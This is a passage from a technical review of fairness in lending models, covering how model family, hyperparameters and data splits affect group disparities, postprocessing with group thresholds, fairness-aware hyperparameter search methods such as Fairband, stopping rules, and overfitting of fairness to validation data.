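This gives 75% for their selection-rate gaps on the Adult data, 61% on the employment data and 70% on the mortgage data. The rest is variation from retraining. However, each family had only one configuration and kept its default threshold, so these shares combine the effects of family, hyperparameters and score scale, and are upper estimates of what the family alone contributes.

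Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a much larger experiment, *One Model Many Scores*. They used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, building a model for each of the 61,440 combinations of nine design decisions. They measured disparity by race as the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, then calculated how much of the variance in this disparity each decision explained.

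| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How the data were divided into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| That division combined with the threshold rule | 31.3% |
| Threshold rule alone | 8.1% |
| Six combinations that include the model family | 0.6% to 0.8% each |

The family alone did not reach the top ten effects, so it explained at most about 0.5%. That doesn't make families interchangeable, because two of the four options were logistic regression and elastic net, a penalised form of the same model, and all four kept their default hyperparameters. More importantly, the measure took the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training records. With so few people in a group, the result can move from 0 to 1 depending on how the data are split. Simson and colleagues also evaluated every finished model in 28 ways, for example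 by merging minority groups or testing on only one region. For 94.5% of the models, the measured disparity changed by at least 0.9. The groups and the test population therefore have to be the same for every family too.

The best evidence that model family still affects fairness after tuning comes from Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*. They tuned logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines for accuracy and repeated each experiment 20 to 100 times on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. The family had a statistically significant effect in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and fairness measure. On average, forests had the smallest disparities, followed by boosted trees, and logistic regression had the largest.

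These results make it unlikely that poor tuning explains all the differences between families. The size of the effect is unclear, since Bhatti and colleagues report p-values rather than shares of variance. Repeated splits of one dataset also share most of their records, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be. The researchers had introduced missing values into the training data at a rate of 50%. They do not describe matching the families' approval rates.

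Recent work outside tabular data suggests that the share of variance each factor explains is not fixed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared the effects of random seed and degree of compression in speech models. The seed explained 85.3% of the variance in the disparity between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For the other disparities, compression explained most of the variance, at 87.5% for gender and 90.8% for age. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a study of image models, the choice of optimiser (the procedure that updates a network's weights) produced the widest spread in 23 of 35 comparisons, and model size generally mattered least.

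The influence of individual hyperparameters also changes with the data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that the most influential settings of logistic regression changed when the causal relations among the inputs changed, and that none affected fairness consistently. A developer therefore can't rely on another study to determine which setting to fix. None of these studies varies model family, hyperparameters, seeds and splits together on tabular data at matched approval rates, so the share of the differences due to the family remains unknown.

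### The rival proposal: choose for accuracy, then adjust thresholds by group

If thresholds change disparity so much, a lender could pick the most accurate model from any family without considering fairness, then set a separate threshold for each group. With Model P above, a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B approves two people from each group, and the selection-rate gap disappears.

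In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared this approach, called postprocessing, with many alternatives. They combined four families (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five methods that change the training data or the training procedure to reduce disparity. Counting the ordinary versions, this gave 20 pairings. They trained each pairing with 50 random choices of hyperparameters, or 1,000 models for each evaluation. The main experiments covered five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups. They trained 11,000 models in total, including those for a version with only white and Black people and for a smaller medical dataset.

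They measured disparity by equalised odds, which requires both the true-positive and the false-positive rates to be similar. For any two groups a and b, and for both outcomes y, the gap must stay within a tolerance r:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group b, Y = y) ≤ r

Earlier comparisons had often set r to zero for postprocessing while allowing its competitors some disparity. Cruz and Hardt instead found the most accurate group thresholds for each value of r. To compare models that already included a fairness constraint with models that didn't, they used "unprocessing", which means choosing the group thresholds that maximise a model's accuracy with no limit on disparity. This showed how good each model's underlying scores were. They then postprocessed only the model with the highest accuracy on validation data after unprocessing.

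In all 11 evaluations, postprocessing that one model matched or beat all the other models on test data at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while one competing method took ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to optimal, adjusting its thresholds comes close to the best possible result under equalised odds. Boosted trees trained on a million records probably produce scores close enough to optimal for this result to apply.

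This is strong evidence against choosing a less accurate family for its smaller error-rate gap when group thresholds are available. But the family still mattered. The winning model used boosted trees in all five census tasks, and no logistic regression, with or without a fairness method, came near the best combinations of accuracy and disparity. Cruz and Hardt suggest training a variety of algorithms to find near-optimal scores. A lender following their advice would search across families but rank the candidates by accuracy.

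### Limits of group thresholds

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) observes that most postprocessing methods have this requirement. Even if the lender has the information, using it may be unlawful. Under the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5 above, the lender would refuse an applicant from group A who scored 0.55 and approve one from group B who scored 0.52. This explicitly treats applicants differently by group, which is much closer to disparate treatment than choosing between finished models is.

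Some newer methods don't need group labels at decision time. *CAFP* (2026) proposes running a model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averaging the two predictions. But the predictions can differ only if the attribute is one of the model's inputs, and credit models typically can't include it.

The result also depends on the measure. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalised odds. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), separate cut-offs for each group are also the best rule for equalising selection rates, true-positive rates or false-positive rates. For equal precision, the best rule can instead approve people in a group who score below a cut-off and refuse those above it. Exact equalised odds can require random decisions for some applicants. Few lenders could defend either practice to a customer, although in one of Cruz and Hardt's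 examples a tolerance of 5 points removes the need for randomness.

Adjustment can widen a gap that was small to begin with. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a standard threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and domain to equalize selection rates. In one, the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The paper suggests a rule of thumb based on the original gap. Gaps above 20 points predicted that the tool would work in 9 of 14 cases, and gaps below 5 points predicted harm in 3 of 4. With so few cases, the cut-offs are only a rough guide, but they are a reason to measure the gap again after adjusting.

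Results are also less certain on small datasets. Cruz and Hardt found the widest confidence intervals on the medical data, which had about 23,000 training records. They note that scores from smaller datasets may be further from optimal, which would weaken the theoretical argument for postprocessing.

### When an across-family search still helps

A lender has little to gain from comparing model families on fairness if it is allowed to set a separate threshold for each group, has a large dataset and cares mainly about error rates. But most lenders have to apply one threshold to everyone. The gap between groups then depends on how the model ranks people, and switching to another family can change that ranking.

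Model P gives a score of 0.55 to one applicant in group A and 0.52 to one in group B, both of whom would repay. Suppose Model R swaps those two scores and keeps the rest the same. If the lender approves four people, P selects three from A and one from B, while R selects two from each. Both models are equally accurate, but the gap falls from 0.50 to zero. A search is worth running when the families are about equally accurate and rank people differently enough to produce such swaps. The difference should persist over repeated splits at the lender's own approval rate.

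A search can also help when one group is small, even if the law allows a separate threshold for each group. Suppose group B makes up 5% of applicants. One family is 81% accurate for group A and 70% for group B, or 80.45% overall. Another is 80.5% and 78% accurate, or 80.38% overall. A lender choosing by overall accuracy would pick the first family, for a gain of less than a tenth of a point. If that family's errors in group B come from ranking repayers below defaulters, no threshold for that group will correct them. To see that the second family ranks group B better, the lender would have to compare the families' results group by group.

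## How is a joint search over families and hyperparameters run?

To find out which model family ranks the members of a small group best, a lender has to tune every family it considers. Each family has its own settings. For example, only nearest neighbours has a number of neighbours k, and only tree-based families have a tree depth. Researchers call the joint choice of family and settings "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation", or CASH. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) credits Thornton and colleagues with formulating the problem in 2013.

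Let Λ(f) be the set of hyperparameter values that family f allows. A configuration is then a pair (f, λ) with λ in Λ(f). If D is the disparity on validation data, A the accuracy and a the accuracy floor, the lender's problem is

minimise D(f, λ) over all families f and all λ in Λ(f), subject to A(f, λ) ≥ a

*Bayesian Optimization for Simultaneous Selection of Machine Learning Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2025) sets up the same search space but optimizes for accuracy. It calls the problem a black box because there is usually no formula linking a configuration to its result. The lender has to train each model and measure it.

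A search can treat the model family as one more hyperparameter, which *CASHomon Sets* (2026) describes as a common approach. It can also work on two levels, first choosing a family and then tuning within it. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) favours two levels when the candidates need different kinds of optimisation. For example, a lender might compare boosted trees, which need tuning, with a tabular foundation model that it fine-tunes on its own records.

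### A floor, a weight or a frontier

Instead of setting a floor, a lender could combine the two objectives into one score. Cruz and colleagues use

score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose fairness is 1 minus the selection-rate gap, and the candidates are Models 1 and 2 from the lending example plus a model that approves everyone.

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.8 | Score, α = 0.98 |
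|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.804 | 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.803 | **0.804** |
| Model 2 | 0.800 | 0.91 | 0.855 | **0.822** | 0.802 |
| Approve everyone | 0.760 | 1.00 | **0.880** | 0.808 | 0.765 |

Here, equal weights on accuracy and the gap select a model that approves everyone without using the applicants' data. Setting α = 0.8 makes one point of accuracy worth four points of the gap, and few people could say in advance whether that is the right trade-off. Requiring at least 79.5% accuracy rules out approving everyone and selects Model 2.

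A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. A model with 80.2% accuracy and a gap of 16 points would be on the Pareto frontier, since neither Model 1 nor Model 2 beats it on both objectives, but no value of α would select it. This happens wherever the frontier bends inwards. Cruz and colleagues defend the weighted sum because the frontiers they observed mostly bend outwards.

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, do the reverse, maximising accuracy subject to a limit on disparity. This suits an organisation whose regulator has set a definite limit. However, there might be no model that meets the limit, whereas the current model always meets an accuracy floor set at or below its own accuracy.

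A full Pareto search doesn't require a floor or a weight beforehand. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) treat several fairness measures as separate objectives, and people set the weights after seeing the frontier. They argue that nobody can know in advance which limits are achievable, especially when the measures conflict, but they accept that a constrained search takes less computation when the limits are clear. Perrone and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tuned random forests on the Adult data. Two Pareto methods produced a better frontier overall but concentrated less on the models that mattered, those with a gap under 5 points.

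Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues (2023), in *FairPilot*, built an interactive tool that draws each family's frontier on the same plot, so a user can see whether one family beats the others throughout. It trains every combination on a grid of settings, so the number of training runs grows quickly. Five hyperparameters with four values each give 1,024 configurations for a single family, and with the tool's default five-fold cross-validation, that means 5,120 training runs.

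Someone has to choose the floor, limit or weight. Cruz and colleagues leave the choice to the model's stakeholders unless the organisation already knows, for example, what it would pay to avoid one false positive. Perrone and colleagues also want a person to choose the fairness definition. At a lender, the people responsible for credit losses are best placed to set the accuracy floor, and the compliance team is best placed to choose the fairness measure and the groups. If the engineers simply keep a tool's default of α = 0.5, the tool's developers have in effect set the lender's policy.

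### Random search

Random search is the simplest method. The developer picks a family and values for its hyperparameters at random, trains the model on all the training data, and records its accuracy and disparity. When the budget runs out, the developer discards the models below the accuracy floor and keeps the one with the lowest disparity. Cruz and colleagues gave each of their five families an equal chance at every draw.

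If a share q of configurations would be good enough, the chance of finding at least one in n draws is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose 5% of boosted-tree configurations are good enough. A random search over boosted trees alone needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. When the right family isn't known in advance, the search might sample equally from five families. If only boosted trees contain good configurations, each draw then has a 1% chance of being good enough, and the search needs 299 draws.

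Random search wastes many runs on poor settings, but it makes no assumptions about how settings affect the result, and all the runs can happen in parallel. Its draws are independent, which the stopping rule described below requires.

### Constrained Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to train next. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every untried configuration. Perrone and colleagues use two of these, one for error and one for disparity. Their method works as follows:

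1. Train five random configurations and measure the error and disparity of each on validation data.
2. Fit one Gaussian process to the errors and another to the disparities.
3. Give each untried configuration x the score EI(x) × P(D(x) ≤ ε). EI is the expected improvement on the most accurate model within the limit so far, and ε is the limit on disparity.
4. Train the configuration with the highest score and add its results to the data.
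5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the most accurate model within the limit.

Until the search finds a model within the limit, it uses only the probability in step 3. Suppose that after this, one configuration has an expected improvement of 1 point and a 20% chance of meeting the limit, while another has 0.4 points and a 90% chance. Their scores are 0.20 and 0.36, so the method trains the second. A lender with an accuracy floor would instead multiply the expected reduction in disparity by the chance of reaching the floor.

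Perrone and colleagues tested the method with a limit of 5 points on the selection-rate gap. On Adult, it reached its best fair model five times faster than random search. In one plotted run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept refining accurate but unfair forests and never met the limit. Random search met it only with a model no more accurate than predicting the majority outcome for everyone. These comparisons use the same validation data that guided the searches, so they are evidence about speed, not results for new applicants.

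The experiments tuned boosted trees, forests, neural networks and linear models separately. A joint search could run the method once per family and pool the results. A single search over all the families is harder because the standard Gaussian process needs a distance between configurations, and a tree depth of 6 has no obvious distance from a penalty strength of 0.1. Cruz and colleagues raise this objection. They also tried the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, another Bayesian method, which handles settings that exist only for some families. *Bayesian Optimization for Simultaneous Selection of Machine Learning Algorithms and Hyperparameters* instead maps the families' settings into one shared space.

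### Fairband

Fairband saves computation by training many configurations on a little data and dropping the worst early. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, built it on Hyperband, an existing method that works the same way but considers only performance. Fairband ranks configurations by the weighted score above and keeps the top third after each round. The table shows its most aggressive bracket (Hyperband's term for one series of rounds) for a lender with 20,000 training records, 10% of them from group B.

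| Round | Configurations | Share of training data | Records | From group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.2% | 247 | 25 |
| 2 | 27 | 3.7% | 741 | 74 |
| 3 | 9 | 11.1% | 2,222 | 222 |
| 4 | 3 | 33.3% | 6,667 | 667 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 20,000 | 2,000 |

If training time is proportional to the number of records, each round takes as long as training one model on all the data. The lender can therefore try 81 configurations in the time of five full training runs. Four further brackets start with fewer configurations on more data, and the last trains five configurations on all the data. In total, Fairband tries 143 configurations in about the time of 24 full training runs.

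The user can fix α or let Fairband recalculate it in every round:

α = 0.5 × (mean fairness − mean performance) + 0.5

The formula gives more weight to whichever objective the current models do worse on. If the models in a round average 0.8 on fairness and 0.3 on performance, α is 0.75 and performance counts for more. If they average 0.4 on fairness and 0.6 on performance, α is 0.4 and fairness counts for more.

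This is convenient, but unlike an accuracy floor, it makes the trade-off depend on which families are in the search. Suppose the candidates average 0.5 on both objectives, so α is 0.5. The developer then adds an equal number of models from a useless family that treats everyone alike, with fairness of 1.0 and performance of 0.1. The averages become 0.75 and 0.3, and α rises to about 0.73. The search now gives fairness much less weight, even though the lender's needs have not changed.

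Most of Fairband's benefit seems to come from scoring models on fairness at all, rather than from how it uses data. The 2020 experiments included an ordinary random search and a version of it that differed only in giving precision and fairness equal weight when picking the final model. Fairness is the ratio between groups' true-positive rates for school projects (grouped by poverty level) and Adult (by sex), and between their false-positive rates for COMPAS (by race). The table gives results on test data, in per cent.

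| Dataset | Random search: precision / fairness | With fairness in the final choice | Fairband, automatic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| School funding projects | 53.1 / 32.8 | 50.4 / 82.2 | 50.0 / 87.3 |
| Adult | 99.4 / 55.1 | 90.5 / 83.4 | 90.1 / 93.9 |
| COMPAS | 79.7 / 25.8 | 74.8 / 40.7 | 79.2 / 41.6 |

Changing only how the final model is chosen gave 73% to 94% of Fairband's gain in fairness over ordinary random search. A lender without the expertise to run Fairband can therefore get most of the improvement by measuring the disparity of the models it already trains and considering it when choosing one.

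### Does early elimination harm families that need more data?

Fairband relies on the assumption that if one configuration has a better trade-off than another on little data, it will probably still be better on more. This assumption is less reliable when the configurations come from different families. Logistic regression often does nearly as well on 250 records as it ever will, whereas boosted trees may need thousands. Suppose the two score 0.80 and 0.76 in the first round but would reach 0.81 and 0.86 on all the data. If at least 27 other configurations score above 0.76, Fairband drops the boosted trees after the first round.

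Fairness estimates are also misleading at this stage. In the example above, the first-round models learn about group B from only 25 people. Cruz and colleagues found that as Fairband's first bracket moved to larger slices of the bank-fraud data, the fairness of its best models fell sharply and their performance rose. Early rounds may therefore favour configurations that look fair only because they have learned little. The automatic weight partly corrects for this by emphasising performance when performance is low. The published procedure can return the configuration with the highest score from any round, so a lender should retrain the finalists on all the data before choosing.

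The brackets that start with more data offer some protection, but they contain few configurations. If five families are equally likely to be sampled, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that none of the last bracket's five configurations are boosted trees.

Cruz and colleagues report that the proportion of Pareto-optimal models rose from round to round, and they take this as confirmation that the strategy works. But this compares survivors with models trained on less data, so it can't show whether a discarded configuration would have overtaken them with more data. The bank-fraud experiment is better evidence, because boosted trees survived and won. However, it had over 500,000 applications, so even 1.2% of the data is thousands of records. A lender with less data could start with a larger share, or keep the top third within each family during the early rounds.

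### Screening families before tuning

Screening families at their default settings and tuning only the best one is a harsher form of early elimination. It can discard the family that would be best after tuning, as in the earlier example of boosted trees and logistic regression. How often this happens depends on how much each family's gap varies across settings.

Suppose family P has an average gap of 8 points across random settings, with a standard deviation of 1, and family Q has an average gap of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that all configurations meet the accuracy floor, the gaps are roughly normally distributed, and the default settings are a typical draw.

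| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 8 | 10 |
| Chance of the lower gap with one configuration each | 74% | 26% |
| Expected lowest gap among 20 configurations | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Screening discards Q about three times in four, although Q would usually win after 20 tries. With 40 runs, giving 20 to each family would do better on average than giving almost all of them to P. This advantage is real only if the spread comes from true differences between configurations, because measurement error would also make Q's best result look good.

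*Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) argues that the best family is the one with the best achievable result, not the best average over its settings. It treats the families as slot machines played by a gambler who keeps only the largest single payout. The search gradually gives more runs to families that look capable of an exceptional result, which places it between screening and an equal split. To use this method for fairness, a lender could count only models that reach the floor and set a higher payout for lower disparity.

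Perrone and colleagues provide evidence that default settings are a poor basis for screening because they leave out the adjustments most likely to help. They found that the hyperparameters that most affected the selection-rate gap were mostly those that prevent overfitting, such as tree depth for forests and penalty strength for linear models. When they fixed the most influential one at its default value, fewer configurations on the Adult data had gaps under 5 points.

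Choosing a family from past experience is also risky. In *FairRF*, d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026) ran the same Pareto search on five families in eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They compared the frontiers by hypervolume, the area of the plot that a frontier dominates, so higher is better. Random forests came first in five of the eight cases, though one was a tie to three decimal places. On Adult, forests were best when the sensitive attribute was race (0.124 against 0.108 for logistic regression), but logistic regression was best when it was sex (0.245 against 0.230). Their tool uses only random forests, which is a reasonable default, but the forests' hypervolume was 6% below the best family's on Adult with sex and 9% below on a medical dataset.

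### When can a lender stop?

A search could continue indefinitely, and a lender that may have to justify its model in court needs a reason for stopping. Hays and colleagues provide one. Each new model can improve on the best gap so far, u, only if its own gap is lower, so

expected gain from the next model = (chance that it beats u) × (average improvement when it does)

The improvement can't be more than u itself, because the gap can't fall below zero. For the chance, Hays and colleagues prove an upper bound that depends only on the number of models trained, t, and an acceptable failure probability, δ:

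p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)), for t of 2 or more

The lender stops when u × p(t) is too small to justify the cost of another model. The bounds below are for δ = 5% and a best gap of 0.06.

| Models trained | Chance that the next one is better, at most | Expected gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.439 | 0.026 |
| 60 | 0.113 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

Suppose another model costs $500 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000. Training it is worthwhile only if the expected reduction is at least half a point (0.005). The rule then stops the search after 87 models if the best gap is still 0.06.

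The bound is deliberately cautious. Averaged over many searches, the 61st model beats the previous 60 one time in 61, or 1.6%. The rule uses 11.3% because it must also hold when the first 60 models happen to be poor, and no matter when the lender decides to stop. In the experiments, the true expected gain after about 60 models was hundredths of a percentage point, and following the rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary. If better models are at least as rare as worse ones near the bottom of the range, the lender can halve the bound on the gain.

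The rule requires the lender to fix the training procedure in advance and draw each model independently. The procedure may choose a family and its settings at random, so the rule can cover a joint random search. It does not cover Bayesian optimisation, Fairband or any other method that uses earlier results to choose the next model. Hays and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Only models that reach the accuracy floor count towards t. If one in four models reaches it, the lender needs about 240 training runs to get 60 that count.

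Averaging across families in a joint search can also hide a promising one. After 60 models, a family that the procedure picks one time in five could beat the current best in up to 56% of its draws and still be within the bound, since 0.2 × 0.56 is about 0.11. Applying the rule to each family separately would avoid this but would require more runs.

The selection effect usually makes the best measured gap lower than the model's true gap. The guarantee's last assumption is that this measurement error does not shrink, on average, as the search finds lower measured gaps. Hays and colleagues simulated searches of 100 models and counted a failure whenever the true expected gain exceeded the bound at any point, with a target failure rate of 5%. When they gave the rule the true gaps, it failed fewer than ten times across all the searches. When they measured the gaps on limited data, it failed much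 more often in some cases.

| Family | Adult | Employment (Folktables) | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 7.7% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Boosted trees | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their simulation, which drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of 5,000 models and so produced jumps that a real search would smooth out. They expect the assumption to hold in practice, which is plausible, but they have not tested it on a real search. A lender with a few thousand records should not present the result as a 95% guarantee.

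### Automated tools in 2026

Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools run these searches with little human involvement, and some also choose how to prepare the data. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, added fairness to a tool that selects the data's rows and columns, the model family and its hyperparameters. The tool keeps a population of 25 candidate pipelines and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It scores each pipeline with a weight of 0.8 on performance and 0.2 on the average of three fairness measures. They chose these weights after preliminary experiments, so a lender would need to set its own.

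Each search ran for 30 minutes and was repeated 150 times on each of three datasets. Searching for fairness as well as performance improved fairness by 14.5% on average and reduced performance by 9.4%, compared with searching for performance alone. The fairness-aware searches also returned a wider range of model families, including simpler ones such as logistic regression, while the ordinary searches mostly returned ensembles. A lender that settled on a model family after an accuracy-only search would have missed these simpler models.

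The averages make the improvement look more general than it was. On Adult, the selection-rate gap fell by only 4% and the measure of unequal error rates from 0.99 to 0.97, where 1 is the worst possible value. Simões and Correia compared every combination of age, race and sex and took the largest difference, so a few very small groups probably determined the result. On credit-card data, the selection-rate gap fell by 30%, from 0.49 to 0.34, but the share of positive cases the models found also fell by 29%. Selecting 30% fewer people from every group, as shallow forests may do, would shrink the gap just as much. An accuracy floor or a comparison at matched selection rates would have made this easier to detect.

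General-purpose tools are developing quickly but still mostly optimise a single measure of performance. In *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026), a language model proposes hyperparameters for a chosen family, following instructions that specify one primary metric. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* describes each configuration by its scores on earlier datasets instead of its settings, so a forest and a logistic regression can be compared directly. A fairness version would need records of disparities on earlier datasets, which may be a poor guide because the families' rankings changed so much between datasets in published experiments.

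*CASHomon Sets* may be the most useful of these for a lender, because it searches several model families for many models with nearly equal performance rather than a single best model. The lender could then measure each model's disparity and choose among them, without building fairness into the search.

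## How does a fairness search overfit its validation data?

When a lender keeps the model with the lowest disparity on its validation data, that low disparity is partly due to chance, so the model's disparity tends to be larger on new data. The lender can estimate the size of this effect from a few quantities.

### The size of the selection effect

Suppose the validation set contains 2,000 people from group A and 200 from group B who would repay. A model's true-positive rates are 0.88 and 0.80, so its true gap is 0.08, or 8 points. The standard error of the measured gap is

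√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0292

Group B accounts for 94% of the variance under the square root, so even ten times as many repayers from group A would barely reduce the standard error.

Now suppose the lender compares 50 candidates that all have a true gap of 0.08, with independent, normally distributed errors. The lowest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages −2.25, so the lowest measured gap averages

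0.08 − 2.25 × 0.0292 ≈ 0.014

The lender would think it had removed four-fifths of the gap when it had removed none of it.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the candidates face the same validation set. If group B's 200 repayers happen to include many easy cases, every model looks good on them. Only the part of the error that the models don't share can decide which one wins. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the lowest measured gap averages

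0.08 − 2.25 × 0.0292 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.051

A correlation of 0.8 is what we would expect if any two models disagreed about roughly 13 of group B's 200 repayers.

Real candidates also differ in their true gaps. Suppose these vary around 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Call the distance by which a candidate's measured gap falls below the pool's average its measured advantage. If everything is normally distributed, the share of this advantage that should persist on new data is

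0.02² / (0.02² + (1 − 0.8) × 0.0292²) ≈ 0.70

The winner of the 50 then has an average measured gap of 2.6 points and an average true gap of 4.2. The search was still worth running, because it nearly halved the gap and even the best candidate in the pool would have an average true gap of 3.5. But a lender that reported 2.6 points would understate the true gap by 1.6 points on average.

### What makes the effect larger

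Each row after the first changes one thing in the example.

| | Winner's measured gap | Winner's true gap | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.6 points | 4.2 points | 70% |
| 50 repayers in group B instead of 200 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 38% |
| 500 candidates instead of 50 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 70% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 48% |

A smaller group B does the most damage. The winner looks almost perfectly fair, and its true gap is a point wider than before.

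With a larger pool, the lender understates the gap more but still chooses a fairer model. With 500 candidates, the understatement is 2.2 points instead of 1.6. The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues relies on this understatement not shrinking during the search. It could shrink in a search across several families, for example if the lowest measurements came from a family whose gaps the lender can measure precisely.

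Dissimilar families disagree about more people, so they share less of their error. At a correlation of 0.5, two models would disagree on about 32 of the 200 repayers. Searching across families may still be worthwhile, because dissimilar families may also differ more in their true gaps. If the standard deviation of the true gaps also rose from 2 points to 3, 68% of the measured advantage would persist, and the winner's true gap would average 2.4 points.

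A search can also favor model families whose results vary most between retrainings, because those families tend to produce the lowest measurement. On the New York mortgage data, forests and boosted trees both averaged a selection-rate gap of about 19 points, but the forests' gap changed far more with retraining. If a lender trained 25 of each, the lowest gap would be around 9 points and would nearly always come from a forest. That low gap is real if the lender uses that exact model, but many developers retrain the winning configuration on all their data first, and the new forest's gap would probably be back near 19 points.

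### Validation and test results side by side

Cruz and colleagues published both validation and test results for their searches. The table compares Fairband, with its weight set automatically, to ordinary Hyperband, which ignores fairness. Fairness is again a ratio between groups' rates, in per cent, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of Fairband's validation lead over Hyperband that remained on test data.

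| Dataset | Fairband: validation | Fairband: test | Hyperband: validation | Hyperband: test | Lead that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud (2021) | 68.1 | 74.2 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 109% |
| Adult (2021) | 94.7 | 90.9 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 89% |
| School projects (2021) | 98.2 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 35.0 | 74% |
| COMPAS (2021) | 95.8 | 90.0 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 77% |
| COMPAS (2020) | 97.0 | 41.6 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 22% |

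On bank fraud, fairness was higher on the test data than on the validation data for all seven search methods in the study, including three that ignored fairness. The test applicants were evidently easier to treat equally, so the rise doesn't rule out a selection effect. Fairband's ratio was 2.1 times Hyperband's on both sets, so it kept all of its relative advantage. Because the study had over 500,000 applications, nearly all of them honest, it could measure false-positive rates precisely, which left little noise for a search to exploit.

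The clearest sign of selection is in the school funding data, where each kind of search lost the most on the measure it used to choose models. From validation to test data, the four searches that considered fairness lost 12 to 18 points of fairness, while the three that ignored it gained 6 to 8. The searches that ignored fairness lost 6 to 8 points of precision, and the others lost less than 4.

COMPAS is the smallest dataset, and its 2020 result is the worst in the table. In that paper, Cruz and colleagues blamed the dataset's size and a strict threshold, which they set on validation data so that the model flagged only 2% of people who did not reoffend. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 such people, half from each group. A 2% rate produces about 20 false positives. Even if the true rates were equal, the measured ratio between the two groups' rates would typically be only about 0.7, because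 a split such as 8 and 12 is common. A search that finds a ratio of 0.97 has probably found a lucky split. At 10%, the limit in the 2021 paper, there would be about 100 false positives and the typical ratio would be about 0.85.

The 2020 paper also shows that a longer search may add little on small data. Random search with fairness considered in the final choice reached a fairness score of 77.2 on the COMPAS validation set, and Fairband, which tries about six times as many configurations, reached 97.0. On test data, they scored 40.7 and 41.6. Someone looking only at the validation results would have thought Fairband was about 20 points fairer, when the difference on test data was too small to matter.

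All these figures are averages over 15 searches, but each dataset had one validation set and one test set, so another split could have changed every row.

A model can also overfit fairness during training, before selection. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained large networks to find five conditions in chest X-rays, with penalties for treating men and women differently. With a penalty on unequal error rates, the average difference in AUC between the sexes was 0.002 on training data and 0.087 on test data. Without it, the differences were 0.002 and 0.047. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly looks fair on that data whether or not it is. Calculating the penalty on separate validation data did not help, as the test difference was 0.091. The test set held only 234 images, so the ranking of the penalties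 is uncertain. It is safer to conclude that a lender should never judge a flexible model family's fairness on its training data.

### When tuning makes the model worse

An optimistic measurement doesn't always lead to a bad choice, as the example with 500 candidates showed. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two problems. They call the difference between the winner's true error and its validation error "meta-overfitting". "Overtuning" occurs when the search replaces its leading configuration with one that looks better but is actually worse:

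overtuning = true error of the final leader − lowest true error of any leader so far

They divide this by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first configuration, and call the result relative overtuning. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%, and later leaders have 18%, 16% and 17%. Overtuning is 1 point and the largest improvement is 4 points, so relative overtuning is 1/4, which means the search has lost a quarter of its best gain. If the last leader had a true error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 5/4, and the lender would have done better not to tune.

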